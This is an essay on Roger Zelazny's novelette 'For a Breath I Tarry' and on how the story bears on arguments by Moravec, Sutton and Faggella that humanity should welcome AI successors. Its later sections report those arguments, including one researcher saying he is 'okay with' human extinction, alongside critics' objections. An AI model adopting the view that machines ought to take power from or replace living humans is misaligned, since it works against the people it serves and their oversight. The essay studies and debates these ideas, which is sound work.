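# Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" in debates on machine successors to humanity

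## The story and its sources

"For a Breath I Tarry" is a 1966 science fiction novelette by the American writer Roger Zelazny. In the story, humans have died out, the machines they left behind keep rebuilding the Earth, and one machine, Frost, sets out to become a man. The plot bears on a question people now ask about artificial intelligence: if machines outlast humanity, does anything human go on with them? In that debate, a machine successor is an artificial mind, or a civilisation of them, that takes humanity's place in shaping the future. Some writers welcome the prospect, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called such machines humanity's "mind children".

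Michael Moorcock published the story in his magazine *New Worlds* in March 1966, and the magazine *Fantastic* ran it that September, according to Author Wars' *For a Breath I Tarry*. In 1967 it was a finalist for a Hugo, one of science fiction's main prizes. The Hugo Awards' *1967 Hugo Awards* lists nine finalists for best novelette, two of them by Zelazny, with Jack Vance's "The Last Castle" as the winner. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Roger Zelazny Chronology* lists seven anthologies that included the story between 1967 and 2009. In *Roger Zelazny Interview*, Johnson reports that Zelazny named it and his novel *Lord of Light* as the two works he liked best, or that best reflected his writing.

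### Two authorities and an accident

*For a Breath I Tarry* (Zelazny, 1967) does not fully explain how humanity ended. A stray atomic missile and a dry phrase about human politics extending into atomic physics point to nuclear war. One group retreated to Bright Defile, a city high in the Andes, but failed to preserve themselves and their culture there. The last man on Earth died when a mining machine, digging near his burrow, accidentally scooped him up with a load of ore and crushed him.

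Before humanity died out, people placed a machine called Solcom in orbit, with the power to rebuild the world. They buried a second machine, Divcom, deep underground as a reserve, with orders to take over if Solcom was damaged. A missile hit Solcom, Divcom started running, and Solcom then repaired itself. Divcom holds that any damage transferred command, while Solcom reads the order as meaning irreparable damage, which it never suffered.

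The people who wrote the order are dead, and nobody else can say what they meant by it. Solcom and Divcom cannot settle the matter by force, since neither can reach the other, or by argument, since each judges the other's logic by its own. Divcom says that if a man existed, it would call him in to show Solcom its error. Solcom replies that it will yield only to true logic. Each machine therefore continues to build its own works and demolish the other's.

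Frost is unusual because Solcom created him during a solar flare. The flare lasted a little over thirty-six hours and threw Solcom into a state that Zelazny describes as madness while Solcom was structuring Frost's circuits. When the flare ended, Frost was complete. He passed every test, but Solcom noticed something different about him, so it gave him a name and a personal pronoun, which it hardly ever did. Nobody could find out what the difference was, because opening his sealed circuits would have destroyed them.

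Frost is a silver-blue cube, forty feet on a side. He governs the northern half of the Earth from the North Pole, and the Beta-Machine governs the southern half from the South Pole. His work takes only a few hours a day, but he has an unexplained compulsion to always run at full capacity, so he takes up the study of Man as a hobby. His diggers have turned up old knives and carved tusks in the Arctic, which Solcom identifies as relics of primitive Man. In a century of searching, he also finds some bathtubs, seventeen buttons, half a toilet seat and part of a symphony. When Frost asks what Man was like, Solcom tells him that "the tool does not describe the designer" and that he has no need to know more.

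### Measuring and feeling

A small machine named Mordel, a turret on a rolling barbell, now arrives at the Pole with a book on human physiology. Ninety years later he returns with a history of the world and A. E. Housman's poetry collection *A Shropshire Lad*. Frost asks him about the nature of Man, and Mordel answers that Man did not know measurement. Frost objects that people who built machines must have measured things. Mordel agrees that people could measure with tools, but says they did not know the world through measurement.

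Mordel pulls a piece of ice out of the snow to show how Frost differs from a man. Frost can immediately state the ice's composition, dimensions, weight and temperature. A man could not do that, but he would know that the ice is cold.

Frost replies that "cold" is a relative term, and that he would know cold if he knew the temperature below which an object counts as cold to a man. Mordel says that this would only be one more measurement, since cold is a sensation and depends on having a human body. Frost then proposes to find a conversion factor, given enough data. Mordel answers that this would make him aware of cold's existence, "but not of the thing itself". He explains that human perceptions were organic and gave rise to feelings, which led to further feelings, until a person's awareness was far removed from the object that started it. A machine can describe this process in every detail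 but cannot undergo it. Mordel's other example is rhyme. Frost has scanned Housman's poems and registered that the line-endings sound alike, but he cannot say why anyone would want them to.

Frost and Mordel disagree about whether a complete description of the ice, and of the man holding it, would leave anything out. Frost thinks it would not, because he believes that whatever exists is knowable. Mordel thinks it would leave out the experience. But his argument has a gap that Frost eventually exploits. If feeling depends on human physiology, then Frost lacks a body, and a body can be made.

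Mordel is also no neutral party. He serves Divcom, and he has come to recruit. He offers Frost the surviving Library of Man, a tour of humanity's remaining wonders and anything else he wants short of manhood itself. In return Frost must go underground and work for Divcom for as long as he functions. Mordel suggests that payment fall due after a century, then raises the figure by steps to a millennium. Frost refuses every date and proposes a different kind of condition:

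- Divcom supplies everything that Mordel has promised.
- Frost evaluates the data, and either becomes a man or admits that it cannot be done.
- If he admits it, he enters Divcom's service.
- If he succeeds, Divcom has no claim on him, because it can have no claim on a man.

Mordel sees that Frost could fail and not admit it, so Frost agrees that his own knowledge of failure will count as an admission. Mordel may inspect Frost's circuits every half-century to see whether he has concluded that he failed, and Frost cannot stop himself from drawing that conclusion if the evidence supports it. Solcom is kept informed throughout but does not reply, and Frost takes the silence as permission.

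### From books to bodies

Frost starts by reading the Library at 100 to 150 volumes a week, finishing more than half a million books in a little over a century. He then moves on to films, and after those to hairbrushes, blueprints, a baseball and the tops of several Mason jars. None of this makes him a man, but he does not conclude that he has failed.

Next he tries the senses. He builds himself copies of human eyes, ears, nose and taste organs, and has Mordel direct him to a place among the redwoods of California that people used to find beautiful. The sunset strikes him as a sunrise in reverse. While they are there, the Ancient Ore-Crusher, the machine that killed the last man, comes by. It could not stop its hammer in time, and Solcom condemned it to carry the bones for ever and tell the story to everyone it met. Because it carries a man, its words have the force of a man's, and any machine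 that hears it must stand still and listen without answering. When it has gone, Frost tears out his new sense organs. He says he is not yet a man, or the Crusher would have recognized him.

Frost fares no better with improved sense organs at the Grand Canyon or Niagara Falls, so he turns to art. In Bright Defile, which lies in Beta's territory, he examines a sealed gallery and finds only shapes and pigments. Beta's mechanical spiders drive him out on Solcom's orders, and Solcom rebukes him for trespassing. Beta later tells him that it would not have asked him to leave without those orders. Frost looks for a human reply and says thank you.

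Frost then makes three works. The first is a statue of a horrified old woman, an excellent copy of one in the gallery, and Mordel tells him that a work of art is art only the first time. The second is a stone cube, which Frost says is a self-portrait. The third is a painting of a lake and trees, with colours and proportions varied at random. Mordel is less sure about this one. He says human artists picked out what seemed significant to the human condition, which only someone who had experienced that condition could recognise. Divcom studies the painting for nearly a century before ruling that it is not art, and Solcom agrees.

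Frost returns to the Pole, thinks for decades, and starts to design a laboratory. Under the polar ice he finds the frozen bodies of twelve men and five women. Solcom, silent since the trespass, makes him recite the standing order on burying the dead. Frost keeps alive whatever cells he can revive and buries the rest in coffins of the prescribed design. From the cells he grows hundreds of human bodies with blank brains. He tells Mordel that he plans to transfer the pattern of his awareness into one of them, and he credits Mordel with the idea that manhood depends on a human physiology.

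Curious about the trip to Bright Defile, Beta has kept asking for data and has by now read the whole Library. Beta asks Frost what he will do if he succeeds. Frost has never considered it, and answers, "I will – just – be a Man."

### The verdict

On the day of the transfer, armies from both sides surround the laboratory. Solcom forbids the experiment. Frost asks what the rebuilding is for, and Solcom can only tell him that Man ordered it and that nobody may question Man's orders. Frost says Man wanted a place for his own species to live and that a house is no good with nobody in it. Solcom threatens to destroy him. Frost answers that the transmission has begun and that destroying him now would be murdering a man.

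The trial lasts five minutes. The body on the table moves, screams, falls to the floor and weeps. When Mordel asks it for orders, it manages to say only "I – fear!" The equipment then returns Frost to his own circuits, and he announces that he has failed. He says there was too much light and noise, and nothing he could measure. He says that it cannot be done and that nothing matters, including the rebuilding, the Earth and himself.

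Under the bargain, this admission makes Frost Divcom's property, and Divcom claims him at once. But the machines start to treat the admission as evidence that he is a man. Solcom observes that only a man can know fear, and Beta asks whether anything but a man can know despair. Divcom orders its servants to bring Frost, but they will not touch him. Mordel, asked for his opinion, says that Frost is a man. Beta wants him put back in the body until he adjusts to it, and Frost begs them not to, insisting that he is no man. Solcom still does not know what he is, and the machines face a conflict, since if he is a man they must obey him but must also protect his life.

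The Ore-Crusher rolls in and begins its story. Frost tells it to go away and crush ore, and it stops, sets down the bones, and leaves. No machine has ever been able to interrupt it, let alone dismiss it, so this ends the doubt. Until then, the evidence for Frost's fear and despair was what he said, and a machine that had read half a million books might have found the words without having the feelings. The Crusher's obedience is a different kind of evidence, though strictly it shows only whom the Crusher will obey, not what Frost feels. Frost is also back inside the metal cube when he gives the order.

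They return Frost to the body against his will. He asks whether Mordel has no pity. Mordel says no, he knows only measurement, then adds that he also knows duty.

Six months later Frost can walk, talk and dress himself, but he can no longer hear Solcom and Divcom unless Mordel relays their words. They ask him which of them is the proper controller of the Earth. He laughs and says that both are right and both wrong, and that only a man can appreciate it. He directs them to stop destroying each other's work, giving Solcom his old post in the north and Divcom the south, and both agree. Neither has won the argument, but they now have a man to ask, as Divcom had once wished. Frost then calls Beta, says that he is lonely, and offers Beta a pair of human hands. Beta accepts, and Frost names Bright Defile as the place to meet. Zelazny calls Beta "her" only in the closing line.

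### What Zelazny borrowed

A 2018 Robotics Through Science Fiction review, *For a Breath I Tarry*, calls the story the robot version of Job, Faust, Genesis and the last temptation of Christ. The story takes some of its wording from Job. In the Bible, Satan tells God that he has been going to and fro in the earth, and God asks whether he has considered his servant Job. In Zelazny's version, Divcom's robots do the wandering, and Solcom asks Divcom, "Do you know my servant Frost ...?" Zelazny also reverses the test, since Divcom's agent brings Frost presents, whereas Satan strips Job of everything he has.

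Goethe had already reworked the scene from Job for the prologue to *Faust*. In the translation at German History in Documents and Images, the Lord asks Mephistopheles, "Know'st thou my servant, Faust?", so Zelazny's line could come from either book. Zelazny certainly knew *Faust*. In Ward's *Interview with Dr. Christopher S. Kovacs and Warren Lapine* (2018), Kovacs, who wrote a literary biography of Zelazny, includes it among the works that influenced him. Zelazny changes the terms of the wager so that Frost loses if he gives up, whereas Faust loses if he ever finds a moment so satisfying that he wants it to stay.

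Frost works on the first statue for six days and looks at it on the seventh, a timetable taken from Genesis. God found his work very good at the same stage, but Frost feels nothing because he is looking at a copy.

The title *For a Breath I Tarry* comes from Housman's *From far, from eve and morning*, a three-stanza poem in *A Shropshire Lad*. Its speaker, a human being briefly put together by the winds and soon to be scattered, asks someone to take his hand and speak while there is time. At the end of the story, Frost recites the first stanza to Beta, and Beta supplies the second. Taking the hand is a simple gesture of closeness in the poem, but Beta, a machine, has to point out that there are no hands to take, which leads Frost to offer a pair. They stop before the third stanza, in which the speaker offers help before he takes his "endless way" to the winds. Frost's last words to Beta differ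 between printed copies. In one, he repeats the inscription on the monument at Bright Defile, that Judgment Day cannot be "put off"; in another, it cannot be "delayed for overlong".

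## How critics and readers have understood Frost

Academic critics took up "For a Breath I Tarry" in the 1980s. *Experiment as Heroic Quest in Zelazny's 'For a Breath I Tarry'* (Rhodes, 1985) treats Frost's experiment as a hero's quest, and in 1986 Thomas Morrissey wrote about the story as a myth of nuclear war. According to *Alvaro Zinos-Amaro Reviews Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox* (Zinos-Amaro, 2021), Cox's study of Zelazny also analyses the story in detail. Much of the other commentary comes from readers in online reviews and forums. It is mostly brief, though some of it raises problems that the story leaves open.

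### Scripture and the bargain

Many readers start with the obvious borrowings from the Bible and *Faust*. The Robotics Through Science Fiction review adds that Zelazny rarely wrote about either Christianity or robots, but this story combines them. In a 2015 review on the Goodreads page for the French edition, *Le temps d'un souffle, je m'attarde*, a reader named Rachel sees an inverted origin story, with Man as God and the machine as man.

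The capital letters in Zelazny's 1967 text support Rachel's reading. The machines usually refer to Man as "He" and "Him", as believers write of God. They speak of protecting "his life" while they are still arguing about Frost, but once the Ore-Crusher has obeyed him, Divcom says that they must protect "His life". After six months in a body, Frost says that only "a man", with a small *m*, can appreciate his ruling. The capitals are not perfectly regular, but the reverence seems to belong to the machines, and Frost drops it when he becomes a man.

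The review's comparison with the last temptation of Christ may refer to Nikos Kazantzakis's novel of that name, in which the dying Jesus imagines living out an ordinary human life. If so, Frost's position is the reverse, since he sets out to get such a life and then begs to be spared it.

The French publisher's blurb on Goodreads calls Frost a metal Faust tempted by the impossible. The comparison works best at the point where the bargain breaks down. The bargain allows for Frost either to become a man or to conclude that he cannot, and he does both. His sincere admission of failure entitles Divcom to claim him, but Divcom can have no claim on a man. Mordel had worried that Frost might fail and refuse to admit it, but nobody had considered that he might succeed and sincerely deny it. Frost escapes Divcom without outwitting it, because the others recognise that he is a man before he does.

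### War and rebirth

In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a bibliography of atomic-war fiction, Brians summarizes the plot in one sentence, saying that long after a nuclear war has wiped out humanity, "a supercomputer struggles to recreate it". This describes the possible result of Frost's work better than his aim, which is to become a man himself. When Beta asks what he will do afterwards, he has no plan for anyone else. He first argues that the rebuilt Earth needs people when Solcom forbids the experiment and he has to defend it.

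Morrissey's *Zelazny: Mythmaker of Nuclear War* (1986) develops this reading more fully. It discusses the story alongside three other works in which Zelazny dealt with nuclear war: *This Immortal*, "Damnation Alley" and *Deus Irae*. Morrissey argues that Zelazny assumes his readers already find such a war unacceptable, and so gives them heroes out of myth instead of trying to shock them. Morrissey sees Frost as a risen god, a new Adam and the founder of the Incas at once. The Inca comparison presumably rests on Bright Defile, the city in the Andes where Frost asks Beta to join him.

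Morrissey sees the human mind as a mix of Apollonian and Dionysian elements, roughly order and reason combined with passion and frenzy. In his view, this mix makes people both creative and self-destructive. Frost and Conrad, the hero of *This Immortal*, balance the two, so a new Golden Age may follow. In the other two works, even the best minds might not save the species. Morrissey finds a warning in all four works that no hero may be big enough to save people who blow up their world.

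The evidence that Frost is balanced is rather thin. It is mainly his ruling on Solcom and Divcom, which ends a long and wasteful conflict without deciding who was right. By then he had been human for six months, and Zelazny says Frost no longer knew measurement as he once had, so he may have lost some of the Apollonian half. And if the human mixture caused the war, a new Adam with the same mixture could cause another. The text supports nothing firmer than Morrissey's claim that a Golden Age "may" come.

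Elsewhere in the same book, Brians (2016) writes, without reference to Zelazny, that most nuclear-war fiction avoids extinction and depicts survivors instead. The few writers who do consider extinction, he finds, often invent some fantastic escape from it. One exception is Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains", in which an automated house keeps running after its family has died and finally destroys itself. Goran Lowie, a Goodreads reader, compared Zelazny's story with Bradbury's in 2020.

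Zelazny's plot is less usual than either. Every human being dies, the last by accident, and a machine brings humanity back more than ten thousand years later. Brians also complains that writers who shrink from extinction cannot imagine political action that would prevent the war. That complaint fits this story too, since human politics appears only as what led to the missiles.

### What a machine can know

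Most readers who discuss Frost's mind begin with Mordel's speech about the piece of ice. Giovanna Clairval, who opened a discussion of the story on the SFF Chronicles forum, says the difference is that the machine measures and the human feels. Clinton, in a 2026 Goodreads review, calls this a classic philosophical problem and asks whether knowing all about fear or beauty would let Frost experience either. Philosophers now usually discuss the problem through Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Zelazny's story had already appeared in a philosophy textbook, *Thought Probes* (1981), which Brians lists among the story's reprints.

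In Jackson's case the question is whether the scientist learns anything new on first seeing colour. Frost's five minutes in a body correspond to that moment. Afterwards he complains of the light and noise, but he also starts to name something else and says, "I do not know what to call it." He has encountered something he had not found in half a million books, as Mordel predicted. Mordel's claim that all the data in the universe would not make Frost a man is harder to judge, because data alone did not make him one, but Frost used data to grow the body that did.

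A Goodreads reviewer who signs as Science and Fiction says that knowledge cannot replace lived experience because humans react to the world through their senses. The redwood scene seems to support this. A LibraryThing reviewer who likes to photograph sunsets notes Frost's flat response to one and jokes that it helps to have been human all one's life. But Frost has working eyes, ears and a nose when he watches that sunset, and he still feels nothing after he rebuilds his senses with organic parts. Mordel tells him that many creatures had senses equivalent to Man's without being men. In the story, then, senses are not enough either, and Frost feels something only when his awareness runs in a human nervous system.

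The plot makes it hard to accept the French publisher's claim, in a blurb on Goodreads, that the story announces in advance the defeat of attempts to digitise the human brain. Mordel's line that there is no formula for a feeling could support this reading, but Frost maps the pattern of his awareness, transmits it into a brain and has it sent back to his circuits, where he goes on despairing. None of this could happen if a mind could not exist as a pattern in a machine.

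Thai Son, another Goodreads reader, wrote in 2013 that he does not believe a consciousness could come from transmitted data, and asked whether the human Frost continues the old one or is a clone with an implanted memory. The human Frost remembers his "old job" and his work with Beta, but so would a clone with implanted memories. When Mordel asks the machine Frost whether that was really him in the body, Frost tells Mordel to go away. Zelazny keeps calling both of them Frost and does not resolve the question.

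Some readers think feeling is the wrong test of being human. On SFF Chronicles, Clairval argues that what makes someone human is compassion, the ability to feel what another person feels, and that people have to grow into it. Another member agrees that compassion makes a better person but asks whether being human requires it, and suggests that everyone may have some, though in many people it hardly shows. The story supports Clairval's view less than one might expect. Frost begs for pity before he has shown any, and he calls Beta because he is lonely. Mordel, who says he knows only measurement and duty, is the one who tells the weeping body not to cry and offers to help.

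In remarks from 1989, printed in *A Few Words from Roger Zelazny, Part Five* (Krulik, 2016), Zelazny said he was interested in where the human ends and the machine begins. He had often thought of writing about someone who changes by stages from one into the other, and possibly back again. He also imagined a robot becoming human while a human became a robot, and suggested a jukebox and a pop singer for the parts. He spoke of this as a story he might still write, although his 1966 story about Frost had already shown a machine becoming human. His comments on that story appear in the 2009 collection *Power & Light*, under the heading *A Word from Zelazny (For a Breath I Tarry)*.

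### A new Adam or a mind made mortal

Readers who find the ending hopeful usually compare it to Eden. The Goodreads reviewer Science and Fiction says the last sentence leaves us at the gateway to the Garden, and wishes Zelazny had written the rest as a novel. Owen, on the same page, calls it a robot Eden with curiosity in place of temptation. Much in the story supports their reading. Frost laughs for the first time, Solcom and Divcom accept his directive at once, the last man's bones will get a grave, and the Ore-Crusher can return to crushing ore. Beta wants hands, and Frost has hundreds of bodies available.

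The case for a tragic ending rests on what the change does to Frost. His first human words are "I – fear!", and the machines identify him as a man by his fear and despair, not by pleasure or affection. He begs them not to put him back, and they do it anyway. He had watched over half the Earth for ten thousand years, and now he needs Mordel's help even to hear Solcom. He will also die, although nobody in the story says so. Clinton thinks mortality may be the key to the story, so he quotes Housman's poem in full, including the stanza about departure that Frost and Beta leave out.

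Bright Defile can support either view. It is a place to begin for Morrissey's new Adam, but it is also where people last tried to save themselves and failed. The monument whose warning Frost repeats to Beta is a jagged half-globe. Brians observes that in Bradbury's "The Million-Year Picnic" hope depends on a clean break with earlier human history. Frost makes no such break, since he has read every surviving human book and chooses to start again in humanity's last city.

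Both readings can largely hold, because the hopeful one is about the species and the tragic one is about Frost. Humanity may get a second chance through the sacrifice of a mind that did not want to be the means. The readings do conflict over whether Frost comes to accept what has happened to him. His laugh and his call to Beta suggest that he does. He also does not ask again to go back into his circuits, but this proves little, because the machines have already refused that request once, on the ground that they must keep a man's life within his body, and would presumably refuse again.

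Beta's case is different because Beta agrees. But Beta was also the first to propose forcing Frost back into the body, and has only observed his terror. If Mordel was right about the ice, Beta cannot yet know what it means to say "Yes, I would."

### Does the story flatter its readers?

One can object that the story flatters human beings. The most powerful machine on Earth spends centuries trying to become human, and the others will stop work for a box of human bones. Solcom tells Frost that Man created logic and was therefore superior to it. In *Graham Sleight's Yesterday's Tomorrows*, a general essay on Zelazny, Sleight (2011) calls him the sort of author who always seems to be flattering the reader. Sleight is describing Zelazny's confident, allusive prose, but the remark also suits this plot well.

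The best reply is that the praise of Man comes from machines that cannot check it. When Frost repeats Solcom's remark about logic, Beta asks who told him. Frost names Solcom, and Beta says, "Then it must be correct." By then the reader has seen Zelazny's dry phrase about politics and atomic physics, and so knows something about humans that Beta does not. When Frost finally becomes a man, he screams and falls off a table. Morrissey's reading also supports this reply, because it traces human creativity and human self-destruction to the same source.

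This answers the charge that the story portrays people favorably, but not the charge that it makes them too important. Solcom and Divcom have disagreed for ages, and a man settles their dispute in a few sentences, explaining only that it takes a man to appreciate the answer. They obey him because he is human, whether or not he is wise. Clinton objects more narrowly to the use of "Man" for everybody, which he finds annoying and misogynist. The ending does little to answer this objection, since Beta becomes "her" only in the last line, as the second human being, with a body that Frost provides.

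### The story in writing about AI

No named AI researcher or writer on AI risk is known to have discussed the story. A reader wrote on the Time Team site that they had looked for it because researchers in AI and consciousness had mentioned it, but acknowledged that the mentions may have been in lists of classic science fiction. The novelist Mark Lawrence read it while writing a book about consciousness in AI. He wrote on Goodreads in 2024 that he was not sure it contained any new ideas, but he thought its ideas were well expressed.

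Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) studies more than 200 works about computers and robots, so it would have been a natural place to discuss Frost's story. The publisher's abstract, reproduced in xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction*, names 24 of the writers whose work Warrick examines, including Michael Moorcock, who first published the story, but not Zelazny.

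## Whether Frost is the kind of heir that successor arguments welcome

Writers on AI have not discussed Frost, but several have argued that humanity should welcome heirs rather like him. The best-known arguments come from Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, who runs events and interviews about what he calls a "worthy successor". The comparison with Zelazny's story is this report's own.

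### Moravec's mind children

Moravec worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and made his case in *Mind Children* (1988). He begins by observing that people inherit through both genes and culture. Genes once fixed almost everything about an organism, but humans also depend on a growing stock of culture, which Moravec says is held in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture has changed much faster since the invention of movable type. When a person dies, their genes usually survive, reshuffled, in children and relatives, but much of what they learned is lost.

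So far culture has needed human beings to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without people. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover" and says that humanity will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He does not consider this a loss. Platt reported in *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile for *Wired*, that Moravec regards the robots as a continuation of humanity and thinks they would no more end it than children end the generation before them.

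All of this except the last step is a forecast. Culture might one day manage without people, and that might still be a terrible loss. The case for welcoming machine successors therefore rests mostly on calling them our "children", and it is not obvious that the comparison can support it. Ordinary children succeed parents who were going to die anyway, and the children are human too. Moravec partly answers this by arguing that humans in their present form will sooner or later face something they cannot survive, whether from climate shifts, disease or a large meteor. That is a reason to have heirs in reserve, but it does not show that they should take over while people are still alive.

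Frost is already a mind child in Moravec's sense when the story opens. A machine built him, and he later reads every surviving book. Yet culture in Zelazny's world has not advanced since the machines took over. They have kept themselves running for ten thousand years, and as far as the reader can tell, nobody makes anything new until Frost tries.

Moravec could fairly reply that Zelazny left out self-improvement. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagines company branches in space whose parent firms on Earth have failed. With no human voters to direct them, these branches alter themselves, and the laws built into them gradually matter less. Solcom and Divcom have also outlived their makers, but their orders never lose force, and they are still fighting over the meaning of one clause. Moravec does expect his machines to keep a few basic principles that they deliberately leave unquestioned,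 as a guide in a future too complex to predict. Solcom's rule that nobody may question Man's orders is such a principle, and it keeps the machines stuck as well as loyal.

### Frost goes the other way

Moravec's 1994 plan lets most people stay on Earth and live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies. Anyone who wants to grow far beyond the human range must give up legal standing as a human being, take a severance payment and leave the planet. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes". Frost does the reverse, giving up his powers as a machine for a human body.

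Frost's human body is the kind Moravec complains about. Moravec told Platt that the human form is clearly not designed for a scientist, because the brain has little capacity and starts to deteriorate just as its owner begins to figure things out. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he recalls being disappointed as a child to find that he was not a robot. The wish to be a machine is still current. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which, as one guest remembered it, the host told the guests they were the last generation that would have to think about procreating biologically, since people could now upload their minds instead. Frost instead downloads his mind into a human body and asks Beta to do the same.

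This is a weak refutation. Frost is one fictional machine with an unexplained compulsion, so his choice is not evidence of what real machines would want. Moravec also predicted something quite close to Frost's hobby. He expected advanced machines to be interested in humans, as humans are in the origins of life, and even to re-create human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. He told Platt that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were. Frost attempts something similar with relics and frozen cells.

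Moravec's machines and Frost differ in what they would count as bringing people back. The machines would hold humanity as a simulation, which Moravec says would use few of their resources, especially after data compression had removed whatever "isn't important". They might treat the simulated people as real, but would study them from outside, much as Frost first studied the ice. Frost comes to think that he cannot understand people this way and has to become one.

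In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) gave a reason to think Frost might be right. He objected that Moravec makes light of the possibility that a human being who cannot die is not a human being at all. He added that people can appreciate art from distant times and places because they share its makers' helplessness in the face of death. This would explain why Frost, who is ten thousand years old, sees only shapes and pigments in the gallery at Bright Defile. Zelazny does not say so, however, and Mordel attributes the failure to a lack of human experience in general. Moravec might accept the loss, since he asked Platt whether people really wanted more millennia of the "same old human soap opera".

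Lester del Rey had already written a story closer to Moravec's view. In "Though Dreamers Die" (1944), a plague destroys humanity and the last man leaves its hopes to his robots. The robots will carry on those hopes without needing human bodies, and nobody suggests that they are incomplete as robots.

### Whether Frost was worthy already

Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in his 1994 paper, but left readers to decide whether humanity would have produced one or transformed itself. Faggella has turned the phrase into a standard that machines could fail. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his interview series as being about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as asking for more capability and intelligence, but he doesn't consider these enough.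 He has also named two essential traits, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and open up new kinds of experience and value. In January 2026, he again discussed two such traits in Wright's *AI After Us*, along with forms of succession to avoid.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York where Faggella explained why he wants humanity to have a successor. He compares consciousness, with its capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it now. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce forms of bliss and value that people cannot imagine, he thinks people should let it.

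Frost is easily capable enough. He also does well on autopoiesis, since he chooses his own goal and eventually redesigns himself, while the other machines mostly follow instructions given long ago.

It is difficult to tell whether Frost is conscious. In another of Faggella's interviews, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition for humans to give way. Before the transfer, the evidence suggests that Frost is not conscious, since he feels nothing even at the sunset. But he despairs after he returns to his circuits, and if the despair is real, those circuits can support feeling. Zelazny leaves open whether they always could but nothing had prompted a feeling before, or whether the mind that came back was different from the one that left.

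If Frost was conscious all along, the Earth already had a worthy successor to humanity. By Faggella's reckoning, the ending is then a step backwards, because Frost goes from a machine that has lasted ten thousand years to a human body that will die in a few decades. The machines that force Frost back into the body would be making the mistake Faggella warned against, of tying all our moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes".

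If Frost was not conscious as a silver-blue cube, he was a highly capable machine that lacked what Faggella demands of a successor. That would support the demand for consciousness, but it would also mean that consciousness returned to Earth through a human body, not through a better machine. Most of the story fits this reading more naturally, though Frost's despair makes it hard to be sure.

The other machines ask whether Frost is a man, not whether he is worthy, and a mind could be conscious and good and still fail that test. Moravec would require less. He told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove otherwise. Frost's case shows a weakness in relying on what a machine says about itself, since he sincerely denies being a man and the others overrule him.

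One guest at the New York symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with" humanity not surviving, because AI systems had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Frost also learns from human text when he reads the Library, but neither he nor Mordel thinks that this has made him human.

### Sutton's case for accepting succession

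Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
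- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will take over. He allows that this could turn out well or badly, so he needs a further argument for welcoming it. He appeals to the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects them to understand the minds they design and so be able to change them. He thinks humans should be proud of this, and that we can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again calls AI the universe's inevitable next big step, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

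Patel accepted all four premises but was not reassured by them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over events, and that he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel used the Bolshevik Revolution, which was also a change from something bad, to show that wanting change doesn't settle which change to want.

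Zelazny's plot conflicts with Sutton's fourth premise. Solcom and Divcom obey Frost after he has lost most of his powers. Sutton would probably dislike their obedience. In a 2023 discussion that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may be a good criticism of how people built Solcom. But anyone who makes it concedes that intelligence does not bring power by itself, because a very intelligent machine may not want power, or may want to give it to somebody else.

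Frost also fits poorly into an age of design, because a solar flare accidentally made him unusual. If he and Beta have children, they will presumably reproduce the way humans did, without needing to understand how it works.

Sutton wants the change to be voluntary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he also opposes centralised control and calls cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". Solcom and Divcom have no central authority over them, yet they cooperate only when a man tells them to, and the machines forced that man into his body.

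### An empty Earth and an occupied one

Frost inherits from people who destroyed themselves. The present dispute is mostly about machines replacing people who are still alive, which is much harder to justify. An heir to an empty Earth only has to be better than nothing, but justifying the displacement of living people would require showing that the heir is better than they are and that somebody had the right to make the exchange.

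Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider a case more like Zelazny's. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But climate change or an incurable virus might bring humanity close to extinction anyway, and for that emergency they consider a successor that could preserve human value and pass it on. The people in Zelazny's story made a similar provision when they put Solcom in orbit. They ordered it to rebuild the world but seem to have left no instructions about keeping anything of themselves alive, a task Frost takes up on his own.

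The Ore-Crusher killed the last man by accident, and nothing in the story corresponds to the view Vox found among successionists that AI should take over even if humanity goes extinct. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would mainly have to come about by force or trickery. Frost uses neither against any human, and he is innocent because nobody is left to displace. A company that built a successor today could not claim innocence on that ground, since humans are still alive.

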